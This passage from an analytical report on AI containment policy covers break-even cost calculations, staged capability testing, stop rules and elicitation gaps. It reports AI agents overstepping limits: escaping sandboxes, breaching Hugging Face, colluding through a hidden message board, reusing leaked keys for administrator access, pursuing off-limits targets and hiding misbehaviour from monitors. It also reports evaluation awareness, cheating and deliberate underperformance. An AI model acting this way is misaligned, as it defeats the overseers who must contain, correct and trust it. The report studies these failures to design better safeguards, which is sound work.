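The easiest rule is to keep the containment level used for the last assessed model. This relies on a measured result instead of a forecast, causes no delay, and lets staff keep using the systems they know. It may be adequate for a minor revision of an existing model. For a new generation, it assumes that the model will be no more dangerous than its predecessor, even though the developer is usually trying to make it more capable. Capabilities can also rise quickly between two releases. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports OpenAI's results on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into practice systems. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max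 scored 76% that November. The later model was specialized for coding, so part of the rise may not reflect general progress. But a developer that had used GPT-5's score to set containment for the later model would still have underestimated its ability on these challenges.

Adding a margin allows for some progress and still needs no scaling curve. It is also easy to explain and audit, but its size is hard to choose. In the example, any margin of less than 25 percentage points leaves model 5 at the standard level. The developer might reasonably pick 20 points, since no model in its series has gained more than 15 over the one before. However, OpenAI's scores rose by 49 points in three months, and an equal rise in log-odds would take model 4 from 35% to about 82%. A margin based on past gains protects against ordinary progress but fails when progress speeds up and the developer most needs it.

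The top of the forecast range accounts for planned changes, such as a larger reinforcement learning run, and the range widens when the developer knows less. The rule therefore becomes stricter as uncertainty grows, which gives developers a reason to improve their forecasts to avoid unnecessary strictness, but also a reason to make them look more accurate than they are. For example, model 5 would get standard containment if the developer used the much narrower range that comes from the fit alone. Someone who does not gain from a quick start should estimate the error from the record of past forecasts, though even an honestly estimated range can miss a sudden jump.

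Applying maximum containment to every new model removes the need for a forecast that someone could manipulate, and it reduces the harm from a sudden jump in capability. OpenAI moved part of the way towards this in December 2025, when it began to assume that new models could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025). That assumption covered several kinds of safeguards, and "high" was not the top category in OpenAI's framework. The main objections to a universal maximum are that small and weak models would go through the same delays as the most dangerous ones, and that staff who can see that a precaution is pointless for their own model may take it less seriously for others. The maximum is also only the strictest level the developer has built so far, and a strong enough model may need more.

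A developer can apply different rules to different components. It makes sense to use a central stop or encrypted storage for weights with every new model, because once built, they cost relatively little to extend to another one. Isolation that forces engineers to rebuild each workload is expensive, so the developer should use the forecast to decide when to require it. OpenAI's practice is roughly similar. According to 凤凰网, Control Room already covers all of the company's frontier research workloads, while in August the company reserved its strictest safeguards for particular models and kinds of work.

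### Setting the level by model or by workload

A developer that sets the level by model contains every use of model 5 in the same way. This is simple because nobody has to judge how risky each job is. But a test in which the model only reads text gets the same containment as one in which it attacks a practice network. Setting the level by workload avoids this unnecessary containment, and it can also protect against older models doing risky work. Anthropic took this approach when it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026. Its Claude models had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions in tests and internal use, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

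Setting the level by workload has a weakness, because a harmless task can still lead to harmful actions. According to 林, the agent in the training job that ran on for two and a half hours in September was searching for information about people when it found a way to contact an outside service. Anyone classifying that job by its purpose would probably have assigned it a low level. It is better to classify a job by what the model can reach and whether it can run code than by its intended task.

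OpenAI combines the two approaches. In August it required the strictest safeguards for all workloads involving Astra or its specialised cyber models, and for cyber-related workloads on any other model. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, beyond the training and evaluation runs that its rules already covered. In effect, each job gets the stricter of the level for its model and the level for its type of work. This seems the best arrangement for the running model. However, the developer has to protect the weights at the level the model requires, because they are equally valuable to a thief whatever job the model is doing.

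### The break-even calculation

Whichever way it classifies the work, the developer still has to decide how likely danger must be before the strict level is worth its cost. It can compare the expected losses with five quantities:

- p is the chance that the model is above the capability threshold.
- q is the chance of serious harm if a model above the threshold has only standard containment.
- L is the loss if that harm occurs.
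- r is the share of the risk that strict containment removes.
- C is the extra cost of strict containment.

With standard containment, the expected loss is p × q × L. Strict containment removes a share r of that loss but adds C, so the developer should use it when

p × q × L × r > C

Dividing both sides by q × L × r gives the break-even probability, above which strict containment is worth its cost:

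p* = C / (q × L × r)

Suppose that for model 5 the developer estimates q at 5%, L at $2 billion, r at 90% and C at $20 million. The estimate for q is low because most poorly contained models would not cause a disaster, even if they were capable of it. If the model were certain to be above the threshold, strict containment would prevent an expected loss of q × L × r, or $90 million. The break-even probability is therefore 20 / 90, or about 22%. The forecast probability that model 5 is above the threshold was 31%, so strict containment would prevent an expected loss of about $28 million at a cost of $20 million, and the developer should start model 5 at the strict level.

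The top-of-range rule is more cautious than the break-even calculation. Only 5% of the forecast distribution lies above the top of a 90% range, so the rule requires strict containment whenever the chance of crossing the threshold exceeds 5%. With the same figures and a forecast error of 0.5 in log-odds, it would put any model with a central forecast above about 40% under strict containment, while the break-even calculation would do so only above about 51%. A developer that trusts its estimates of loss and cost can save money by using the calculation, but for one that doesn't, the extra caution may be worth paying for.

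The formula also works for a single workload. A test in which the model only reads text might have a q of 0.5%. At the same cost, the break-even probability would be over 200%, so no forecast could justify the strict level for that test alone. A test with hacking tools might have a q well above 5%. Once the developer has built the strict environment for one model, moving the next one into it is cheaper. If C fell to $4 million, the break-even probability would drop to about 4%. Much of the objection to using the maximum level for every model therefore weakens over time.

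### Where the calculation is weak

#### The size of the loss

L is the least certain of the five quantities, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Loss if serious harm occurs | Break-even probability | Level for model 5 at p = 31% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 89% | Standard |
| $1 billion | 44% | Standard |
| $2 billion | 22% | Strict |
| $10 billion | 4.4% | Strict |
| $100 billion | 0.44% | Strict |

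The decision changes at a loss of about $1.4 billion. Nobody can estimate the damage from an unprecedented accident precisely enough to know whether it would exceed that figure. For comparison, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on legal definitions and counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. At a loss of $1 billion, the developer would choose standard containment, but that is the lower limit of the category, so using it as the expected loss would leave out worse accidents.

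L should be an average over all the ways the harm could turn out, and rare extreme outcomes can dominate an average. If 99 out of 100 serious incidents would cost $1 billion each and the other would cost $100 billion, the average is about $2 billion, and half of that comes from the extreme case. Someone who imagined a typical incident would put L at $1 billion and choose the weaker containment. Estimating the worst cases separately is therefore better than asking experts for a single most likely figure.

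#### The share of risk removed

The choice is less sensitive to the estimate of r, since the strict level remains worthwhile in the example until r falls below about 65%. But r is still easy to overestimate. OpenAI tried to measure part of it by replaying a small set of internal sessions in which a model had taken misaligned actions, this time with its new monitoring in place. The new monitoring caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. This is a sensible test, but the sessions contained only misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about, and it had improved its monitoring after studying such failures. The monitoring is likely to perform worse on new kinds of misbehaviour.

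Deliberately attacking the containment gives better evidence. OpenAI set teams of its strongest models to attack an isolated copy of its research environment, as 林 describes, and gave them source code, configurations and information about potential weaknesses. Some tests assumed that an inner barrier had already failed, to check whether the outer network would still contain the agents. The agents found real flaws, which led to repairs, but no easy way out that the monitors would miss. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to Constantin, so it also adds to C. OpenAI still expects future models to find flaws it does not know about, so an estimate of r based on today's models may be too high for a stronger one.

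#### Losses that nobody can reverse

The formula gives the same weight to a certain loss of $2 billion and a 1% chance of losing $200 billion, although a society can recover from the smaller loss and might not recover from the larger one. Starting with containment that is too loose is also harder to correct than starting too strictly. The developer may lose the weights, and tightening containment afterwards won't get them back. Starting too strictly loses some time and money, but the developer can relax containment once it has evidence that the model is weak enough. Both considerations favour the strict level when the calculation is close, as it is in the example.

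A developer can also set a limit on the probability of serious harm, whatever the costs. In the example, the probability of serious harm (p × q) is about 1 in 65 with standard containment and about 1 in 650 with strict containment. A developer with a limit of 1 in 1,000 could not run model 5 at either level.

#### Who bears the loss

Most of the damage from a serious incident would fall on people outside the company, while the company bears nearly all of C. If the developer in the example counted only its own losses, it would choose strict containment only if it expected to bear more than about 72% of the total. A company that expected to bear a quarter of the loss would have a break-even probability of 89%, so it would choose the standard level. L therefore has to include harm to everyone. C can also be misjudged, because a company that falls behind a competitor suffers a real loss, but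 the public may lose little if another company releases a similar product first. Counting the company's loss in full and leaving out harm to outsiders both bias the result toward the standard level.

People who are rewarded for finishing the model quickly should not be the only ones estimating these numbers, because small changes can reverse the result. Lowering q from 5% to 3.5%, with everything else unchanged, would bring model 5 back to standard containment, and hardly anyone could prove that 3.5% was wrong. If the developer writes down its estimates before calculating the result, a reviewer can at least see whether someone changed them afterwards.

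#### Choices beyond the two levels

Comparing two levels of containment also leaves out the options of waiting to run the model or running it only in ways that can do little harm. These become more attractive when even the strict level leaves too much risk, or when a small delay would produce much better evidence about p. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

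## Testing in stages, from the safest test to the most revealing

In staged testing, the most revealing tests come last because they give the model the tools and time to use whatever dangerous abilities it has. By then, the developer has evidence from safer tests to help choose the containment.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a similar progression, ordered mainly by the resources each stage requires. Developers first compare the new model with older ones on automated benchmarks, which takes days. If the results are inconclusive, they test for particular skills whose absence would stop an attacker, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. If none of these skills is missing, they simulate large parts of an attack, for example by having novices attempt a harmless version of the laboratory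 work with and without the model's help.

When choosing containment, it is better to order the tests by what the model could reach if it misbehaved than by cost, which is an imperfect guide to danger. A trial with novices is expensive, even though the model only answers questions. The break-in at Hugging Face began with a hacking benchmark, which is much easier to run.

### Five stages

Testers start with written questions and give the model no tools. They ask about a failed laboratory step or a flaw in a piece of code, and compare the model's answers with those of experts and older models. They learn what the model knows, but little about whether it can act on that knowledge over many steps. The model can reach only the people who read its answers, so containment means protecting the weights and limiting who can ask the questions and see the results.

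The next stage is short tasks in a closed simulation. The model issues commands as if it had tools, but another program, often a second AI model, makes up the responses. Testers can see which actions the model chooses, including harmful ones, without any command reaching a real system. Some simulators run part of the code the model writes to make the responses more convincing, so they also need a sandbox.

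Testers repeat both kinds of test on early checkpoints during training, and add short tasks that actually run the model's code. The first code to run therefore comes from a version that is probably weaker than the finished model. Each run needs a disposable sandbox with no internet access, and each checkpoint is another copy of the weights to protect. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a benchmark may reveal little about an early model before fine-tuning, the further training that teaches it to follow instructions, so testers may have to fine-tune a copy first.

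Repeated tests also show trends. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later review of a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in. During that run, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. Testing checkpoints for this behaviour might have revealed the increase as it happened.

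After training, testers can let the model work as an agent with limited tools. They leave its refusals in place and give it one practice target, a short time limit and tasks they know to be solvable. This test shows whether the model can combine separate skills into a complete attack, and how it behaves when something blocks it. The model could reach anything the sandbox doesn't close off, so each run needs its own sandbox, live monitoring and an automatic stop if the model contacts anything outside the sandbox.

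Testers should lengthen these runs gradually. OpenAI's long-running model, whose internal use the company paused, once published a result on a public website even though staff had told it to post only to an internal channel. According to OpenAI, the model took about an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox. A half-hour test would probably have missed the behavior.

Testers run full elicitation last, with the model's refusals removed, the best scaffold and a very large computing budget. This gives the best available measure of capability, but testers should assume that the inner sandbox will fail, so they need an outer barrier that holds without it, monitoring of every run, and someone ready to stop the test.

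The choice of tasks also affects the risk. Before the break-in, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the benchmark. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Agents using extremely large amounts of reasoning drove most of the activity. Testers still need the hard tasks, because those show what a stronger model can do. To reduce the risk, they can confirm that each task has a solution, let the model report that it is stuck, and raise the computing budget in steps.

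The developer should decide beforehand which results will let it continue. One reasonable set of rules is:

| Stage | Continue if | Wait if | Do not continue if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Scores are close to the forecast | Scores are far above or below the forecast | The model gives expert help with weapons and its weights are poorly protected |
| Closed simulation | The model stays within its task | It leaves its task and nobody knows why | It often attacks off-limits targets and the next sandbox was not built to withstand that |
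| Early checkpoints | The score is below the alarm level | The score reaches the alarm level | The score passes the capability threshold under standard containment |
| Agent with limited tools | It contacts nothing outside, and monitors catch violations that testers plant | Staff cannot explain an alert | It gets out of the sandbox or disables a monitor |
| Full elicitation | The results support the containment planned for internal deployment | Scores are still rising as the budget grows | It defeats a barrier that internal deployment would rely on |

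A wait lasts until the developer has an explanation, and a refusal to continue lasts until the developer changes the containment or the model. Scores far below the forecast belong in the "wait" column because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, they may come from a faulty test or a model that is deliberately underperforming.

Some dangers need testing earlier than others. According to the Frontier Model Forum, misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide release, so tests for it can come later. But autonomous action, deception and abilities that would be especially dangerous if sophisticated thieves stole the model can matter during training.

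### Testing what a model tries before testing what it can do

Capability is what a model can do, while propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. Full elicitation is most dangerous when a model is both able to break out and inclined to try. A developer can measure this propensity in a simulation, where an attempt harms nobody. If it starts with full elicitation, it learns about the propensity from attempts on its real sandbox. A model that leaves its assigned task in 12% of runs would do so about 120 times in a test of 1,000 runs, and each time it could find a flaw in the sandbox.

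OpenAI built a simulated test of this kind after the Hugging Face break-in. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark involved in the incident, and placed a second copy of each answer in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. Breaking into that service takes about as much effort as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems, so a model is unlikely to do it by accident. OpenAI let its safeguards observe the model but not intervene.

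OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, pursued the off-limits targets in 56% of the simulated runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort, and the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48%, perhaps because the settings differed. The gap between the models is large by any of these figures. Astra solved its assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs, so it avoided the forbidden shortcut even though the shortcut could have helped.

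A rate of 56% does not necessarily rule out full elicitation, but the developer would have to build containment for a model that is likely to attack it. Milder evidence can also justify stronger containment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* placed the model below the company's highest level of cyber capability, but also reported that it was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. A developer that based containment only on the capability level would have ignored the second finding.

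The simulation should use the same version of the model and the same settings as the full elicitation. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT service. Testers who run the simulation with those protections could therefore underestimate the risk of running the full elicitation without them.

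#### What a result of zero cannot show

Astra's result covers two planted services during unusually difficult hacking problems, and OpenAI states that it does not show that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere. Other tests in the same system card support this caution. When Astra met ordinary workplace barriers, such as a message denying it access, it looked for a way around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

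A second simulation of hacking problems gave a much less reassuring result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made it look as if someone had left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated every tool, so nothing real was at risk. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside its task, such as trying to get harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs. A clear written rule is an easy precaution, but a sandbox still has to withstand the remaining attempts.

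The institute's result is also hard to interpret, because Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 12% is weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. But models can be wrong about whether their surroundings are real. The institute pointed out that, in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their task.

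Good behaviour is also less informative when a model is aware that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence either way.

A test built around a known failure can also miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) uses fixed tests to measure known risks, and adds monitoring and adversarial audits, in which investigators search for bad behaviour. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target the off-limits test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The next failure may take a form that neither the training nor the test anticipated. A high rate of attempts is therefore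 a good reason to strengthen containment for the next stage, but finding no attempts does little to justify weakening it.

### How far apart to test checkpoints

A checkpoint test is useful only if it warns the developer before the model becomes dangerous. In the worked example, the log-odds of the test score rise by about 0.78 for each fourfold increase in computation. Suppose the developer tests checkpoints at fourfold intervals and one of them scores 45%, well below the threshold of 60%. Its log-odds are −0.20. By the next test they will have risen to about 0.58, which is a score of 64%, so the model will have crossed the threshold between tests.

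To prevent this, the developer has to set the alarm below the threshold by at least the growth it expects between tests:

alarm log-odds = threshold log-odds − expected rise before the next test

For fourfold intervals, this is 0.41 − 0.78 = −0.37, which corresponds to a score of about 41%. Testing more often allows a higher alarm level.

| Increase in computation between tests | Expected rise in log-odds | Alarm level | Share of the run after the last test before the end |
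|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.78 | 41% | 75% |
| 2 times | 0.39 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.41 times | 0.20 | 55% | 29% |

The last column assumes that the developer uses computing power at a steady rate and tests the model again when training finishes. Tests spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale can leave very long gaps near the end of a run, when the model is most capable. With fourfold spacing, three quarters of the training would pass between the last two tests.

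Even an alarm at 41% allows only for average growth, so a model that scored just below it would have about an even chance of crossing the threshold before the next test. If the forecast error is 0.5 in log-odds, as in the example, reducing that chance to 5% means lowering the alarm by a further 0.82 in log-odds, to about 23%. Model 4, which scored 35%, would already have set it off. If testing at every doubling halved the error, the alarm could go back up to about 40%. More frequent tests cost money, but they let the developer keep a strong guarantee without constant false alarms.

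A change of training method also affects the alarm level. The larger reinforcement learning effort considered earlier would lower the alarm for fourfold intervals from 41% to about 29%. The developer should therefore test before and after any large change of method, regardless of how much computation was used. Between full tests, it can track measures that are easier to obtain, such as loss or partial credit on hard tasks. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun building dashboards that show such measures in real time.

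When the alarm goes off, the developer has to either stop and examine the checkpoint or continue only under containment suited to a model above the threshold. Model 5 already starts at the strict level, so an alarm would be a reason to run the more revealing tests sooner and to check whether that level is strong enough.

### Updating the forecast

The result of each stage also changes the estimated probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose the closed simulation flags 80% of models above the threshold and 10% of those below it. The forecast gave model 5 a 31% chance of being above the threshold, so among 1,000 models with the same forecast, 310 would be above it and 690 below.

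| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total | Chance of being above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 248 | 69 | 317 | 78% |
| No flag | 62 | 621 | 683 | 9% |

The break-even probability for strict containment was 22%, so the two results lead to different choices. With a flag, strict containment costs $20 million and prevents an expected loss of about $70 million. Without a flag, it prevents an expected loss of only about $8 million, so by this calculation the standard level is enough.

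By the same figures, the test is worth about $8 million if the developer can run it before paying for strict containment. The developer would avoid the $20 million expense in 68% of cases, saving an average of $13.7 million, but the dangerous models that the test misses would add $5.6 million in expected losses. If the test costs more than about $8 million, it isn't worth running for this decision alone.

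The result depends heavily on the assumption that the test catches 80% of dangerous models. That figure is hard to verify because developers have few such models to try the test on, and it may be too high because a test can understate what models can do. If the test catches only 40%, a model it doesn't flag still has a 23% chance of being above the threshold, and strict containment remains worthwhile. With the other figures unchanged, the test has to catch at least 43% before a clean result can change the decision. A developer that uses the top of its forecast range in effect tolerates only a 5% chance, so it would keep strict containment even at the 9% that remains after a clean result from a test that catches 80%.

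Passing a second, equally good test would reduce the 9% to about 2%, but only if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. If the model passed both because it recognised it was being tested, the second pass adds almost no evidence. Gathering different kinds of evidence is therefore more useful than repeating the same test, so the developer might follow a simulation with a review of the model's reasoning or an attempt by outsiders to provoke bad behaviour.

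### Who can stop a test and who can approve the next

Stop rules work best if they name events that staff can recognise without a long discussion. A test should stop if the model contacts anything outside its environment, if supposedly separate agents communicate, or if monitoring fails. The rules should also give a score at which testing pauses. Staff should write the rules down in advance, as they do with the estimates of loss and cost. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related practice, preregistration, in which testers record their methods and scoring criteria before they begin. The Forum adds that preregistration is sometimes undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. Testers can still correct a scoring method, provided they record the change and keep every stop rule in force until someone outside the team agrees to alter it.

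Anyone on duty should be able to stop a test, because an unnecessary stop wastes only some time, while missing a necessary one may do irreversible harm. Only someone who does not gain from finishing quickly should approve a restart or the start of the next stage. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most developers keep their testing teams separate from the teams that build the models, and some also separate the testers from the people who make the final decision. It wants those decision-makers to have the authority to halt training as well as release, and to be formally responsible for the remaining risk, so that responsibility does not spread across so many teams that nobody holds it.

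Under the framework OpenAI published in 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. This process suits a decision about moving from one stage to the next, but it is too slow for a test that is going wrong. After the break-in, OpenAI began to write clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. According to its system card, OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that Astra had to pass before internal use, then restricted access for a period before wider use as a coding agent.

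A good procedure can still rest on an unclear standard. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, an August 2026 post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, objected that OpenAI had promised to hold back until it had specified safeguards that would meet its "Critical" standard, but had not published that standard. Even if people inside the company followed every step of the review, outsiders would not learn whether the safeguards were adequate. The post asked companies to publish their criteria before making a decision. This is a fair demand for the conditions that let a test continue, although some containment details may have to stay secret so that attackers can't use them.

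### Outside testers

Outside testers have less reason to protect the developer's schedule, and they may think of tests that the developer did not. The UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI both ran simulations of hard hacking problems with the same model, but the institute's result was 12% and OpenAI's was zero. It makes sense to bring outsiders in as early as the closed simulation, since they can run it without strong containment of their own. Full elicitation at an outside organisation is riskier, because the developer must either secure a second site or provide access to its own.

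How much outsiders can find depends on what the developer gives them. OpenAI's system card reports that Apollo had three days with a nearly final version of Astra, with high-volume access and visible reasoning on two of them. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. When OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate the break-in, it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The earliest warning signs fell outside those dates. METR and Redwood Research (2026) said that OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps, and that this greatly strengthened their report.

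Outsiders can also check whether a developer's own results are trustworthy. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the group gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about GPT-5 to find out whether anything about the model or the tests could make the results misleading. METR also used AI to read through GPT-5's reasoning, which suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose but uncovered many cases of cheating. The checklist relies on honest answers from the developer, so it is most useful alongside evidence that the testers collect themselves.

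METR has since recommended that companies log incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the underlying causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, METR says, independent researchers would do or review the investigations. If a developer tests in stages, the people approving the next test could use such a log to see what happened in earlier ones.

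### How staging fails

Deadlines are the simplest threat. If a stage should take two weeks and the release is in one, the team will be tempted to shorten the stage, or to skip it because the previous model passed. A skipped stage provides no evidence, so in the example the chance that model 5 is above the threshold would stay at 31% and the developer should keep strict containment. Someone in a hurry may instead act as if the model had passed and the chance had fallen to 9%. The developer can reduce the temptation by making strict containment automatic whenever a result is missing. A stage can also be missing because nobody has thought of it. For example, OpenAI built its off-limits test only after the real event that the test imitates.

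Tests that share infrastructure can fail even if the team completes every stage. METR and Redwood Research found that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another made contact through an internal service that all their sandboxes could reach. They shared discoveries and continued one another's work, so the tests no longer measured what one agent could do alone. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and resumed testing, but agents had re-established contact by 8 July.

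Access gained in one test can also carry over into another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how, in a separate test on 19 July, another model found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to give itself administrator access. Judging this second test safe from its own sandbox and tools would have been a mistake. Each stage therefore needs its own services and credentials, and staff should destroy both before the next stage begins.

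Staff can also see a warning and judge it too minor to stop the test. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. Axios reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. According to OpenAI, when the shared service broke down a week later, the leaders handling that incident did not know about the board or understand its importance.

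Each decision may have seemed reasonable to the people making it, because they were looking at one alert, not the whole series. OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on these evaluations, and estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the June alert had already reached people who could act on it. A rule to stop the test after any communication between supposedly isolated agents, however harmless it looks, would have ended the evaluation on 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

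## Allowing for tests that understate what a model can do

If a test finds no dangerous capabilities, the developer should relax containment only if the test would probably have caught a dangerous model. A test can miss one by eliciting less than the model can do. Nobody can measure this elicitation gap directly, because they would need to know what perfect elicitation would produce. But testers can measure how much a score rises when they try harder. If the score is still rising when they stop, the model can do more than they have seen.

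### Poor set-ups and refusals

A model may fail a task only because testers gave it a weak prompt or left out a tool. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways to improve a model after its initial training, such as fine-tuning it to use a web browser. They expressed each improvement as the increase in training computation that would have raised the model's score by the same amount. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

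In the worked example, a fivefold increase in computation adds about 0.91 to the log-odds of the test score. If testers left out one improvement of that size and model 5 scored 40%, it would score about 62% with the improvement, above the 60% threshold. The review dates from 2023 and different improvements helped with different tasks, so the developer can't add 22 points to every result. But leaving out one tool could lower a score by more than the developer expects the fourfold increase in computation between models 4 and 5 to raise it.

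Small details of the prompt can also affect how well a model answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

Refusals can hide an ability completely. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested it on long-form biology questions (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The version intended for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that rewarded it for complying and improved its ability in biology, the model scored higher than human experts on the same questions.

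Partial refusals are easier to overlook. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told models to escape simulated sandboxes without alerting a monitor. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. AISI excluded these runs, and in the weakest sandbox 45% of the remaining attempts succeeded, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If the model also refused 64% of the time in that sandbox, counting refusals as failures would have lowered its success rate to about 16%, making it look hardly more capable than earlier models.

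### Too little computing and too few attempts

Testers can also stop a model too soon. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) ran six models on five general benchmarks with 5 million to 30 million tokens per run. They let each model summarise its earlier work when its context window filled up, and submit up to 999 answers. For each benchmark, they compared the scores at the usual limit and the new one.

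| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
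| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains vary so much that a developer can't apply the same correction to every test. For hacking, the researchers drew on earlier AISI runs of 71 challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten models were still improving at that limit, so even these scores understate what the models could do with more tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues also give a way to check whether a score has levelled off. They subtract the score at half the token limit from the score at the full limit, then divide by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. For example, a model that scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million is improving by about 10 points per tenfold increase. They call growth weak when this gain is below 1 point. A developer could use the same rule to decide when to stop adding compute,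 although a score can also level off because the test limits the number of turns or handles the model's memory badly.

A limit that was high enough for the last model may be too low for the next. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. If the developer in the example tests all five of its models with the same small budget, it will probably understate model 5's capabilities more than model 1's. The scaling curve will then look flatter than it should.

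Letting a model answer more than once also raises its scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each one was correct, and 9.3 points when they did not. Attackers can often see whether an attack has worked, so a hacking test should usually tell the model whether its attack worked and let it try again.

Evaluators also need to repeat each test in separate runs, because a model may succeed only some of the time. The news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries. No earlier model had completed it. If its true success rate was 30%, a team that ran the test only three times would have had a 34% chance of seeing no successes.

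### Tests that are too easy

When a model gets everything right on a test, its score gives only a lower limit on its ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, one of OpenAI's outside testers, reports that Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could be slightly better than Sol at such attacks or much better. A score of 100% also has no finite log-odds, so a developer cannot use it in the kind of forecast used for model 5.

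Harder tests help, but models can soon solve those too. AISI built a practice network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while both Astra models solved it in every completed run. Success rates on this test therefore cannot show which Astra model is stronger.

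OpenAI rebuilt the hacking benchmark ExploitBench using only software flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the old version and 39% on the new one. The new version leaves room to measure stronger models. Recent flaws are also less likely to appear in a model's training data, so part of the difference may be because the old version overstated Astra's ability.

If a model gets the maximum score on a test, the developer can still choose between standard and strict containment. When the threshold for strict containment is 60%, for example, a model that scores 100% clearly needs it. The maximum score is less useful for judging whether strict containment is strong enough, because the test can't measure how far above the threshold the model is.

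### Deliberate underperformance

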